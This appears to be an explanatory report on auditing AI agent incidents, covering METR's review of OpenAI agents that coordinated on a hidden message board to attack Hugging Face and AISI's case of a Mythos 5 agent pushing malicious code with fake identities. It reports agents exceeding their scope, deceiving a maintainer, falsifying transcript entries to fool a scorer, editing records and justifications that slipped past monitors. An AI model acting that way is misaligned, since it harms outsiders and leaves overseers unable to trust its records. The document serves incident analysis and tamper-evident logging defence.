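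Random samples of agents can show whether a behaviour was common. In a sample of 30, nine had received work that came directly or indirectly from one coordinating agent, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. That is enough to establish that the coordinator mattered, but too wide a range to measure its influence precisely.

For speed, the investigators often ran their earlier scanners on only 10 to 30 transcripts, and samples this small will usually miss rare behaviour. The samples also came from the first 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They can show that agents involved in the attack often knew it was out of scope, but they provide less evidence about agents that used the message board without joining the attack.

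The transcripts did not record a time for each action, so the investigators estimated times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. To test this method, they hid known times and predicted them from the surrounding ones. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, although the worst was about nine hours. These tests overrepresent easy cases because most known times are close together. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. The investigators had no comparable set of correct answers for checking the summaries of motives or deception.

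The return visits led to the largest corrections, because each brought more time or more data.

| Visit in 2026 | Material | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, later about 285; the full message board arrived late on the last day | A partial draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time for the message board | A clearer account of the agents' ethical reasoning, and a warning that important events might be missing |
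| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | A chronology of the agents' joint projects, and the discovery that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts |

For the first two visits, the investigators took "PHASEONE", a word that appeared in many messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned from the fuller set of transcripts that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to the most active early coordinator, so the mistake had obscured that agent's role in organising the work.

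The investigators based all the charts and most of the analysis on the final, corrected set, but some passages still describe earlier experiments that they did not repeat. They tried to mark these passages in notes.

### The terms of access

Critics have objected that the team was too small, that OpenAI set too narrow a scope, and that a company should not call a report independent if it has the power to redact it. OpenAI also supplied the free credits and decides whether to invite the investigators back after another incident. On this view, the company gained the publicity of an outside investigation without the kind of scrutiny that an accident investigator would bring to an airline.

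The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and compromised more of its own systems after 13 July. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators asked for and saw one from June, which shows an agent finding a message board that others had already set up. Some critics concluded that the team should have insisted on the earlier transcripts or withdrawn, because the agents had begun coordinating before the events it examined. The investigators say that finding the cause of the behaviour was outside the agreed questions, which they list in the report.

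They also had no access to the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated. Their time was short by METR's standards. Earlier in the year, one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to find weaknesses in part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems.

In response to the charge of dependence, Wijk and colleagues admit that they knew their work might discourage AI developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims. They acknowledge that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered their questions openly, and invited them back when the first data proved inadequate. They took no payment beyond the credits. METR's *Featured Research* describes the same policy for its work with other developers, which have also provided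 access and tokens.

The admission confirms part of the criticism, since readers can't tell which judgement calls the investigators mean. It weakens some findings more than others. OpenAI had little to gain from findings that its agents had attacked another company, had recognised that this was out of scope, and had hardly ever considered telling a human. Those findings remained in the report after OpenAI reviewed it, so they are unlikely to result from its influence. Reassuring findings need more caution, as do topics the report barely mentions.

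### The data an assessor needs

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a post on what an independent investigation of an AI incident could look like. Six of the agreement's seven questions closely match ones in that post. The agreement left out three others that METR had wanted an investigation to cover: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be addressed. Transcripts from a single week could not have answered these. The first requires records of other incidents, the second requires experiments with the model, and the third requires information about its training.

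The investigators had to negotiate for data even on the agreed questions. On 3 August, they sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for a broader set of data, which would make them more confident that they had seen all the relevant activity. They offered to go ahead without it as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose this option because assembling the broader set would have taken substantially longer. The investigators sent a second proposal on 13 August, after the tracing exercise had shown how much was missing. OpenAI replied the next day that it could provide most of what they wanted.

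OpenAI gathered the new transcripts by searching the two models' ExploitGym runs between 7 and 13 July and taking every one that contained both the message board's address and the prefix that agents used for their messages. The earlier set had come from a search for signs of intrusion, which could easily have missed agents that helped to plan the cheating but took no recognisable step in the attack. The simple rule also let the investigators state exactly which runs they had studied, so readers could see which agents might be missing. OpenAI still ran the search because the investigators could request data from its systems but had no direct access to them.

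## Missing and false entries in the Hugging Face transcripts

The transcripts from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had both missing and false entries. Checking a summary against its transcript can expose mistakes in the summary but not in the transcript itself. In the invented shop log, line 9 records that twelve tests passed. If one test had really failed, a summary reporting twelve passes would still match line 9, and a citation to that line would seem to confirm the summary. If lines 5 to 8 were missing from the log, an accurate summary of the remaining lines would describe a routine repair.

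### How OpenAI chose the transcripts

OpenAI had found the investigators' first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. According to METR, these included Hugging Face's domain, names from its internal systems, the vulnerabilities used in the attack, and the address of the agents' message board.

A search like this can only find the kinds of activity the searcher already knows about. If an agent had broken in by a route OpenAI hadn't yet identified, its transcript might have contained none of the expected terms. The board's address alone later matched 1,196 transcripts, so OpenAI must also have narrowed the first set in some other way, or searched fewer runs.

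The second search, for ExploitGym runs that mentioned the board, returned 1,074 transcripts from the unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. It leaves out other models, tests and dates, as well as agents that communicated only by other routes, such as an earlier board elsewhere in the same package store or files on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the package store. The investigators had a similar impression but did not check the figure carefully.

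The two sets total about 1,480 transcripts, but the investigators reviewed only about 1,300 different ones, so roughly 180 were in both. The second search did not return the other 100 or so transcripts in the first set, and neither search alone would have found everything the investigators read.

### Tracing 100 messages

A text search can't reveal how much is missing, because it returns only the transcripts that match. To measure that, the investigators needed outside evidence, which they got from the message board. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains that financial auditors do something similar. They start from outside sources, such as third-party confirmations, and check that each transaction appears in the company's books.

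On their third visit, the investigators repeated their tracing test on the full set of transcripts, using 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July and leaving out files. An analysis agent searched for the tool call that had written each message.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the tool call | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
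| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that period | 2 |
| Found the likely agent but not the tool call, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script probably sent the message, but not the moment of sending | 1 |
| Did not find the agent | 1 |

These counts add up to 101. The four middle rows add up to seven messages, but METR's text gives six. One message may appear twice, since one of the three sent after the end of a transcript came from a script that an agent had left running. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

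The investigators concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it. The transcripts contained less because many of them are missing some of their agent's actions.

A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty about both figures. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true share and *n* is the number of messages in the sample. For 93 out of 100, that is about 2.6 percentage points. A more exact calculation, which works better for shares this close to 100%, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%. For the agents, 99 out of 100 gives an interval from just under 95% to almost 100%. "Well over 95%" is therefore a fair description of the result, but the sample alone doesn't quite rule out a share slightly below 95%.

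The earlier test of the first 285 transcripts traced three of 15 messages, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI traced 25% of about 300 such messages, which narrows the range to about 20% to 30%, without allowing for matches that its search missed.

The test also samples messages rather than agents, so it is poor at detecting agents that wrote little. If 60 agents were missing from the dataset and each had posted once, a sample of 100 from the roughly 63,000 messages would have about a 9% chance of including any of their posts. An agent that read the board without posting could not appear in the sample.

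A message deleted before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July would not appear in the copy. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran the package store. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages, but never succeed, in the transcripts they had. They think it unlikely that deletions materially changed the board, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

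### Gaps and reconstructed times

Most of the transcripts are missing a small amount of activity, partly because of resets. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated computing environment. A reset returned the container and the agent's memory to an earlier state and erased the recent part of the transcript. Messages already on the board survived, so the investigators could use them to identify some of the gaps. The agent that wrote both of the sampled messages in the reset row reasoned about seeing messages under its name that it did not remember sending.

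Other transcripts seem to stop early. The three late messages in the sample appeared on the board 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours after their likely authors' transcripts ended. The last came from the script that an agent had left running, so the agent itself may have finished when its transcript did.

The investigators also estimated the losses from the timing of the resets, which first gave a figure of 7.5% of the agents' running time after they had found the board. They consider that too high and put the loss of activity at 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers can't check the correction. The message test fits the lower estimate but provides little support for it, because two messages in 100 are compatible with a loss of anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

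OpenAI said it could not restore the missing timestamps for individual actions within the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from the moments when an agent saw a clock, assuming that every message in between took equally long.

For example, suppose an agent saw that the time was 12:00 at message 100 and 12:20 at message 140. Message 110 is a quarter of the way through, so its estimated time is 12:05. But if message 105 started a scan that ran for 15 minutes, the other messages took only about eight seconds each, and the agent wrote message 110 at about 12:16.

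Errors like this seem to have been uncommon. When the investigators tested the estimates against known times, mostly in easy cases, 90% were within about a minute and 99.8% were within five minutes.

Even a small error in an estimated time can matter when an auditor wants to know which of two agents acted first. At least three agents appear to have falsified log entries before the agent whose method later spread on the board. The investigators could not explain why the earlier methods had not spread, though one possible explanation they give is that the estimated times are wrong. They also rejected one apparent case of tampering dated to before the board existed, because they thought the time might be far off, the transcript might be out of order, or the event might not have been tampering.

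### False entries

An entry is false if it doesn't match what the system did. The investigators found clear evidence of false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. One shows a simple command followed by output that the command could not have produced. An analysis agent that trusted this entry would have summarised the transcript correctly but misreported what happened.

All the false entries the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests. In the cases they saw, the agents' reasoning about tampering was always about fooling the scorer, never people. The 7% is a share of transcripts, so the share of false entries among all entries must be far smaller.

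The investigators' first scan for deception missed the falsification, and they discovered it only in follow-up analysis. They then wrote a scanner for tampering, which found the 96 transcripts but missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Much of the falsification happened in background processes that the scanner had trouble tracking, and some may have occurred in the missing parts of transcripts. The true number is probably higher than 96.

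The investigators also looked for subtler falsification, and for agents that had falsified many entries for some purpose, and found neither. They argue that tampering without a trace is so far from the crude tests they saw that they would expect to have found some cases in between. The agents also shared their progress on the board, and the investigators saw no messages there reporting such tampering, although they did not search for them thoroughly.

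This makes extensive falsification less likely, but the evidence is indirect. A good enough false entry would look like a true one, and the investigators acknowledge that they might not have been able to detect it from the transcript.

Agents also tried to change existing entries. Many edited log files inside their own containers, but this had no effect on the transcripts, which a separate mechanism recorded. The investigators found no case of an agent changing an earlier transcript entry, but they could not rule it out, particularly after 13 July, when agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems.

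### What a hash chain detects

Auditors can guard against later changes with a tamper-evident log. Such logs usually rely on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, while even a tiny change to the text gives a different one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

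Here *r*ᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function, *h*ᵢ is the new fingerprint and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous one. The chain begins from a fixed value, *h*₀.

Brian Kuan's open-source Python package halo-record, which Help Net Security covered in August 2026, keeps such a chain for AI agents. It runs inside the agent's software and adds a line for each tool call, model call, approval or use of data. Anyone with the file can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission.

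Suppose the shop agent's log had used a chain like this, and someone later replaced the entry about the test file with "Correct the rounding in the discount code". The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Stored fingerprint | Fingerprint recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests: 11 pass, 1 fails | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2 | Change the expected price in the test | b27c | 90e1 |
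| 3 | Run the tests: 12 pass | 5d04 | c8f6 |

A checker who recalculates the second fingerprint gets 90e1 instead of b27c and knows that something has changed. If the editor also replaces b27c with 90e1, the third entry no longer matches, because its stored fingerprint depends on b27c. But if the editor replaces the third fingerprint too, the chain passes the check. The chain also passes if the editor deletes the third entry, since the first two still form a valid chain.

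*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) requires regularly copying the latest fingerprint outside the process that writes the log, because without such a copy the chain of fingerprints exposes only local edits.

A hash chain would not have exposed the 96 falsified transcripts either. Their entries were false from the start, so the chain would have given them valid fingerprints and then protected them from correction. A hash chain also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

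Even with a chain, an auditor needs the full transcript to know exactly what an agent did, because halo-record protects customers' data by storing fingerprints and redacted summaries of the values the agent used.

### Outside witnesses

A witness is a party outside the operator's control that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. In the example, it would store a count of 3 and the fingerprint 5d04. The rebuilt chain would not match because it ends in c8f6, and a chain without its last entry would have only two entries.

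A witness might also have revealed some of the gaps in the Hugging Face transcripts. If it had stored a count of 500 entries before a reset cut the log to 460, the investigators would have known that at least 40 entries were missing, though they could not have recovered them.

An entry is protected only once the witness has stored a fingerprint that covers it. If the witness stores one every hour, someone could change an entry made since the last one and rebuild the chain before the next. The witness also has to be independent, because outsiders can't rely on one run by the operator. A dishonest operator might also show different versions of the log to different checkers. *NovaFabric* (2026) addresses this by having several independent witnesses sign each stored fingerprint before anyone accepts it.

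Numbering the entries helps to locate missing ones. The log in *aiAuthZ* (2026) includes a sequence number in each fingerprint, so its checking software can distinguish a missing entry from an altered one. *HANSARD* (2026) places recorders at points the agent has to pass, such as model calls and tool calls, and numbers the entries in each of these channels separately, so a lost entry leaves a gap in its channel's numbers. But this works only for channels with a recorder, and the Hugging Face agents communicated through a package store that nobody had intended as a channel.

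### A second record the agent can't reach

A witness that stores only fingerprints can't detect a false entry or an unrecorded action. Zhao illustrates this with a company that claims a person approved every email its agent sent. Suppose the agent's log lists two approved emails. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody can confirm the company's claim from the log alone, however many signatures and fingerprints protect it.

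Records from a mail server run by a different team could settle whether there was a third email. Zhao recommends comparing the server's records with the agent's log in both directions. An email that appears only in the server's records is missing from the log, and one that appears only in the log may never have been sent. If people share the agent's account, though, the server's records may not show who sent the third email.

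*Hearsay* (2026) tests checking an agent's log, which the scaffold usually writes, against an outside record. A separate process records every request to the model and every reply. Software then looks for items missing from the scaffold's log and for items that appear only there. Zhao reports that a hash chain the scaffold kept on its own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while comparison with the outside record flagged all 28. Detecting all 28 is still compatible with a true detection rate of about 88%, and planted faults may be easier to find than those of an agent trying to avoid detection.

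The software comparison was essential. Readers who received the outside record without it answered questions about the run no better than before. Most of what they cited from the record was the agent's own words. The record could prove that the agent had written those words, but not that they were true.

A record of model calls would probably not have exposed the false entries in the Hugging Face transcripts. The scaffold passes each tool's output back to the model, so a false output would have appeared in that record too. The investigators would have needed a record of the commands that actually ran, written by a system the agents could not control. Some agents had broken out of their containers, so that system would have had to be well separated from the computers they were using.

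The investigators' message test was a partial comparison of this kind, which looked for the board's messages in the transcripts. In the other direction, they collected about 110,000 apparent messages from the transcripts, far more than the roughly 70,000 messages and files on the board. They attribute most of the surplus to messages that agents tried and failed to post, and some to double counting. That is plausible, but they did not trace each extra message, so the surplus doesn't rule out deletions from the board.

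How much an incomplete record matters depends on the claim being checked. Zhao points out that a single authenticated violation can disprove a claim that an agent always followed a rule, while confirming the claim requires evidence about every relevant action. The missing tenth of the board activity therefore does little to weaken the finding that agents attacked Hugging Face. But the transcripts alone can't establish that every false entry was a small test. In Zhao's scheme, that claim would remain "undecidable" until someone produced an independent record of what the agents ran.

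## Actions and intent in the AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

AISI had outside records of part of an incident in its own cyber tests in July 2026. Its network monitoring flagged the incident, and the code-hosting site GitHub had its own copy of what the agents posted there. These records helped establish what the agents did, but not whether they knew the people they targeted were real.

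AISI's *Incident Report*, a blog post of 4 August 2026 that accompanied a longer technical report, describes tests on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into, for example to find a protected piece of data. Seven models made 122 runs in total. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous behaviour. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

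In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project that it wrongly connected with the exercise. It invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

### How AISI found the actions

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began reading the agent's log within minutes and found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run. Its staff then reviewed all 122 transcripts, using automated scanning and manual expert analysis. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports a total of over 212,000 messages, or about 1,740 per run.

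The activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch an evaluation as it ran, and it noticed the agent only because of the route its traffic took. AISI's post gives no estimate of how many actions the later scanning missed, so the true number could be higher than the 19 found. According to The Hacker News, AISI has also scanned roughly 40,000 earlier runs.

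In the Hugging Face investigation, messages on an outside board exposed gaps in the transcripts. In this incident, an agent altered the outside record by editing its earlier activity on GitHub after a bystander warned that the code was malicious. An auditor who saw only the edited page could have missed what the agent first submitted, whereas the transcript also covered the edit.

### What counted as one action

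AISI counted "distinct actions beyond the scope of the testing parameters", a phrase that doesn't specify how much one action includes. A reader's comment on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) lists seven of the technical report's numbered entries. Three of these are gathering information about the maintainers, setting up email, and the whole multi-stage attempt to insert the code. According to The Hacker News, the agent spent 34 hours on that attempt and went through three versions of the malicious code. A single entry can therefore cover anything from a brief preparation to more than a day's work.

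The total number of actions depends on the unit counted. In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent put the same malicious file into 145 GitHub repositories, where projects store their code. An auditor would count 145 actions in that run if the unit were repositories, but might count only one if it were decisions. Either count could be useful, but readers need to know the unit to compare them.

AISI warned that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents", because most came from a single line of activity by one agent. Once that agent had chosen the project as its way into the range, the research on the maintainers, the false identities and the cover-up all followed. If it had chosen another route, probably none of those actions would have occurred. The 19 cases are therefore much weaker evidence of how often agents behave this way than 19 actions by unconnected agents would be.

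Counting runs reduces this problem, but the runs were also connected. One Mythos 5 agent deliberately left a login credential in public, and agents in three other runs found and used it. At least four of the ten runs were therefore probably linked. About 8% of runs had unsanctioned actions, and that share might have been lower if AISI had tested each agent in isolation.

### Why 17 against 2 is not a comparison of rates

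The two models did not make the same number of runs, and the actions were unevenly spread among them.

| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 |
| Runs with at least one such action | 9 | 1 |
| Share of runs | 21% | 3% |

If the runs had been independent and the conditions equal, a gap between 21% and 3% would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the Sol run was among the runs that used the credential a Mythos 5 agent had left behind, so Sol's count depends partly on Mythos 5. The Hacker News also notes that AISI does not present the split as a comparison, and that the technical report does not establish that the models faced the same conditions.

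Differences in conditions between models could have had a large effect. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. A model with more of those runs would have had more reason to go beyond that scope, although AISI notes that some agents did so even with the right instructions.

Mythos 5 is probably more inclined than Sol to attack outsiders. Better evidence for this comes from later simulations in which every model faced the same 100 scenarios. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, and Sol in 7%.

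### From the technical report to the news

Four qualifications affect how a reader understands the incident: AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, it had switched off safeguards, the attacks failed, and nobody knew whether the model understood that its targets were real people. All four appear in AISI's post, in a detailed account by the cybersecurity news site The Hacker News, and in the passages of the technical report that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. A shorter story by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*, included three of them.

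| Qualification | Technical report | AISI's post | The Hacker News | TRT Haber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet access by design | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Safeguards switched off | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Attempts failed | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Doubt about whether the model knew its targets were real | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped |

The three that remained are simple facts about the test. The doubt about what the model knew takes longer to explain, and a story about deception reads more smoothly without it. TRT Haber also left out the counts and attributed an unprecedented level of deception to both models, so its readers could not tell that Sol took only two of the 19 actions.

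A summary can also keep a qualification but attach it to the wrong thing. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol "after cyber safety classifiers had been disabled". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* has a similar sentence. Readers could easily conclude that Mythos 5 attacked people with its safeguards on. The wording comes from AISI's post, which also mentions the disabled classifiers beside Sol's name in the sentence that divides the actions between the two models. The post makes clear elsewhere that AISI had switched them off for the whole evaluation, but anyone who checked the news stories against only that sentence would have found them accurate.

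The Australian newspaper Shepparton News wrote that the report "underscores the lax state of safeguards" in agent testing. The criticism has some basis, since AISI admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. But "lax" is the newspaper's word, and the article places this judgement among AISI's findings without marking it as opinion.

### Recorded actions, stated reasons and inferred intent

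During the attack on the open-source project, the agent used a second account to endorse its own code. An auditor could make three claims about this, and each needs different evidence.

The claim "The agent posted an endorsement from a second account" describes a recorded action, so an auditor can check it without knowing the agent's reasons. The tool call and its output support the claim, and GitHub's copy of the post can confirm that the call took effect.

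"The agent delayed the post to make the two accounts look unconnected" is a claim about a stated reason. In a figure that Willison reproduces from the technical report, the agent plans the timing "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". To support this claim, an auditor needs the agent's reasoning and where that reasoning falls in the order of events. AISI had only the summarised reasoning that the developer's service returned, so the agent's original wording may have differed. Even the original wording would prove only that the model wrote this reason, not that the reason caused the action.

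The claim that the agent knowingly deceived a real person is an inference about its intent. The plan to make the posts look independent is good evidence that the agent meant to mislead whoever read them. It is much less clear whether the agent knew that the reader was a real person outside the test. The Hacker News reports that the agent at one point rejected a different attack because of the real-world harm, and that shortly before submitting the malicious code it concluded that GitHub was probably real. But an agent could believe that GitHub was real and still take the maintainer for a character created by the test's designers. No single log can show what the agent would have done with better information. To find out, an auditor has to change that information and see whether the behaviour changes.

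Ordinary phrases often combine an action with an intent. For example, AISI writes that the agent "edited its earlier activity to appear harmless". The log records the edit, but the claim that the agent did it to appear harmless needs its own evidence.

The reviewers also used judgement in calling actions "unsanctioned". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI acknowledges in its technical report that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". AISI therefore measured the actions against the scope it had intended, and an agent whose action was labelled "unsanctioned" did not necessarily disobey an instruction.

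### Continuing the run from an edited summary

On 23 October, AISI published its investigation into why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Järviniemi and colleagues took the transcript of the attack up to a key moment, such as just before the agent submitted the malicious code, and compacted it into a summary using the same process as in the original test.

The unedited summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the environment. An agent that continued from it would have received its earlier assumption as an established fact. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

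The researchers started the model from each edited summary and either let it carry on with the task or asked it a direct question about the maintainer or the scope of the test. When the model carried on, it had up to 50 turns, and a simulator without internet access replied to its tool calls. Each model had 25 runs with no clarifications and 25 with each even number of clarifications from 2 to 16, or 225 in all. Claude Opus 5 classified the results. A run counted as a continued attack if the agent completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer.

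Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications before it answered, more than half the time, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in all 25 runs, even with 16 clarifications. After the researchers added a section to the summary that explicitly told the agent not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

AISI is rightly concerned by those three runs, since a safe agent should never ignore such a clear limit. But the fall from 25 attacks to 3 suggests that the agent usually responded to an instruction, after 16 clarifications about the facts had failed to stop it. The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall when AISI clarified that the target was real, but does not mention the effect of the instruction in its list of findings on warnings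 and evidence.

The newspaper's headline also makes the experiments sound like further attacks, but the warnings were edits to a summary, and no real person was at risk in the continued runs. The article adds that the model agreed an attack would be harmful and "subsequently proceeded". In the main experiment, though, the answers and the attacks came from separate continuations of the same summary, so the agent that attacked had not first given that answer.

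Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, applies this retroactively to July, writing that the model continued "despite recognising that its actions could harm a real person". She also calls the work a joint review, although AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses after sharing their findings. Arghire (2026) makes a similar claim in the headline *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, since a model can only ignore a harm it has recognised.

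### The explanations AISI compared

Better evidence changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. This counts against the simplest explanation, which is that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake by weighing the evidence, wrongly concluding that the maintainer was simulated, and acting on that belief. If it had, the better evidence should have changed its actions too.

Järviniemi and colleagues think it more likely that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that would let it continue with the task. They asked models whether the maintainer was real and collected 15 types of invalid justification from the answers. The most common relied on a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this file as a sign that the designers had planted the project as a target, but many human developers keep such files. Another justification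 was circular. The model argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the attack must be the intended route, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably isn't the cause. All the invalid justifications supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. This is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and invalid arguments would tend to support the wrong answer whatever caused them. A better test would include a task the agent could continue only if it believed its target was real. If its invalid arguments then supported that belief, the case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger.

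"Invalid" is also sometimes too strong a word. The file is evidence of a simulation only if it is more likely to appear in a planted project than in a real one. It might be slightly more likely, in which case the file is weak evidence and the model's mistake was to give it too much weight.

AISI also suggests that Anthropic's alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as intended, may work better for direct questions than for long and difficult tasks. This explanation is compatible with motivated reasoning, since training that rewards finished tasks could encourage a model to reason its way past obstacles. AISI did not have the information about training needed to test either idea.

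Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how the researchers worded the question.

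Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the continued runs with attacks contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so auditors who read only the reasoning would miss many cases, as with AISI's count of cheating. An agent's excuses can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning justified its actions. The analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation similarly adopted the attackers' point of view. Judging the actions before reading the reasoning might help auditors avoid this.

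### What AISI left undecided

The continued runs were simulated, so a model that said so was right, even if it gave bad reasons. Such a model may also have acted differently than it would have on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it so often recognised the simulation. They believe their main findings on Mythos 5 still hold, but acknowledge that the reasoning and the answers both come from the model under investigation and that it is unclear how to verify them.

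They also could not determine why newer Anthropic models attacked less often. The newer models may be better aligned, or they may be better at recognising that someone is testing their alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this. According to Kumari, when Anthropic replayed the July transcript from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. Either explanation is compatible with those rates.

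The original agent's beliefs in July also remain uncertain. The experiments make an honest mistake less likely, because Mythos 5 kept attacking even when its summary contained much better information. But they tested the model in a simulation, starting from an edited summary, and the agent in July had neither the clarifications nor the neutral wording. AISI is giving METR access to the transcripts for an independent review.

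## How a log differs from a replayable record

METR can follow what the agents did from a transcript of the July incident, but rerunning any part of it requires more. A replayable record is a log kept with the saved model, settings, tool outputs and environment state needed to run the steps again. People also use "replay" for other things, which require less and are used to answer different questions.

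### Four things called replay

Stepping through a stored transcript shows the recorded messages and tool calls in order without running anything again, as in Hugging Face's animated replay of the attack on its systems. Anthropic published a transcript that readers can use this way, alongside its assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cyber tests. Over about 1,880 actions, Claude Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and uses what it gains from that. A reader can check what the model did and in what order, but not what else it might have done.

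To re-execute a run with recorded tool outputs, software calls the model again with the original inputs and answers each tool call with the output stored in the log instead of running the tool. This tests whether the same model makes the same decisions from the same information. If it does, the auditor has some reason to trust that the log records the right model and settings. A match is no evidence that the tool outputs are true, because the model would receive any false outputs again. The re-execution also cannot continue if the model makes a call that isn't in the log, since there is no stored output to return.

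An auditor can check the recorded outputs by rerunning the commands on a restored copy of the machine. This would expose the false entry that METR found in one Hugging Face transcript, where a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

To continue from a saved point, the auditor loads the model's full context from one step and runs the model from there, usually many times. The auditor can leave the context unchanged to estimate how likely the recorded next step was, or edit it to find out what would have changed that step. Wang and colleagues describe AGDebugger, a debugging tool that lets a developer return to a checkpoint, change a message and continue from there. They note that the resulting branches are alternative continuations and not part of the original history.

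Running the task again from the beginning uses only the starting instructions and environment. Enough runs show how often a model behaves in a certain way on that task.

| Kind of replay | Audit question | Needed besides the log |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping through the transcript | What did the agent do, and in what order? | Nothing |
| Re-executing with recorded tool outputs | Does the same model make the same decisions from the same inputs? | The exact model, the full context at each step and the sampling settings |
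| Continuing from a saved point | How likely was the next step, and what would have changed it? | The exact model, context and settings at that point, with the files and machine state or a simulator in their place |
| Running the task afresh | How often does the model do this? | The exact model, the settings and the starting environment |

### What has to be saved

A model's name is not enough to identify it, because a provider can change the model behind the name. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a version saved before training was complete. Repeating that run with the released Opus 4.6 would test a different model.

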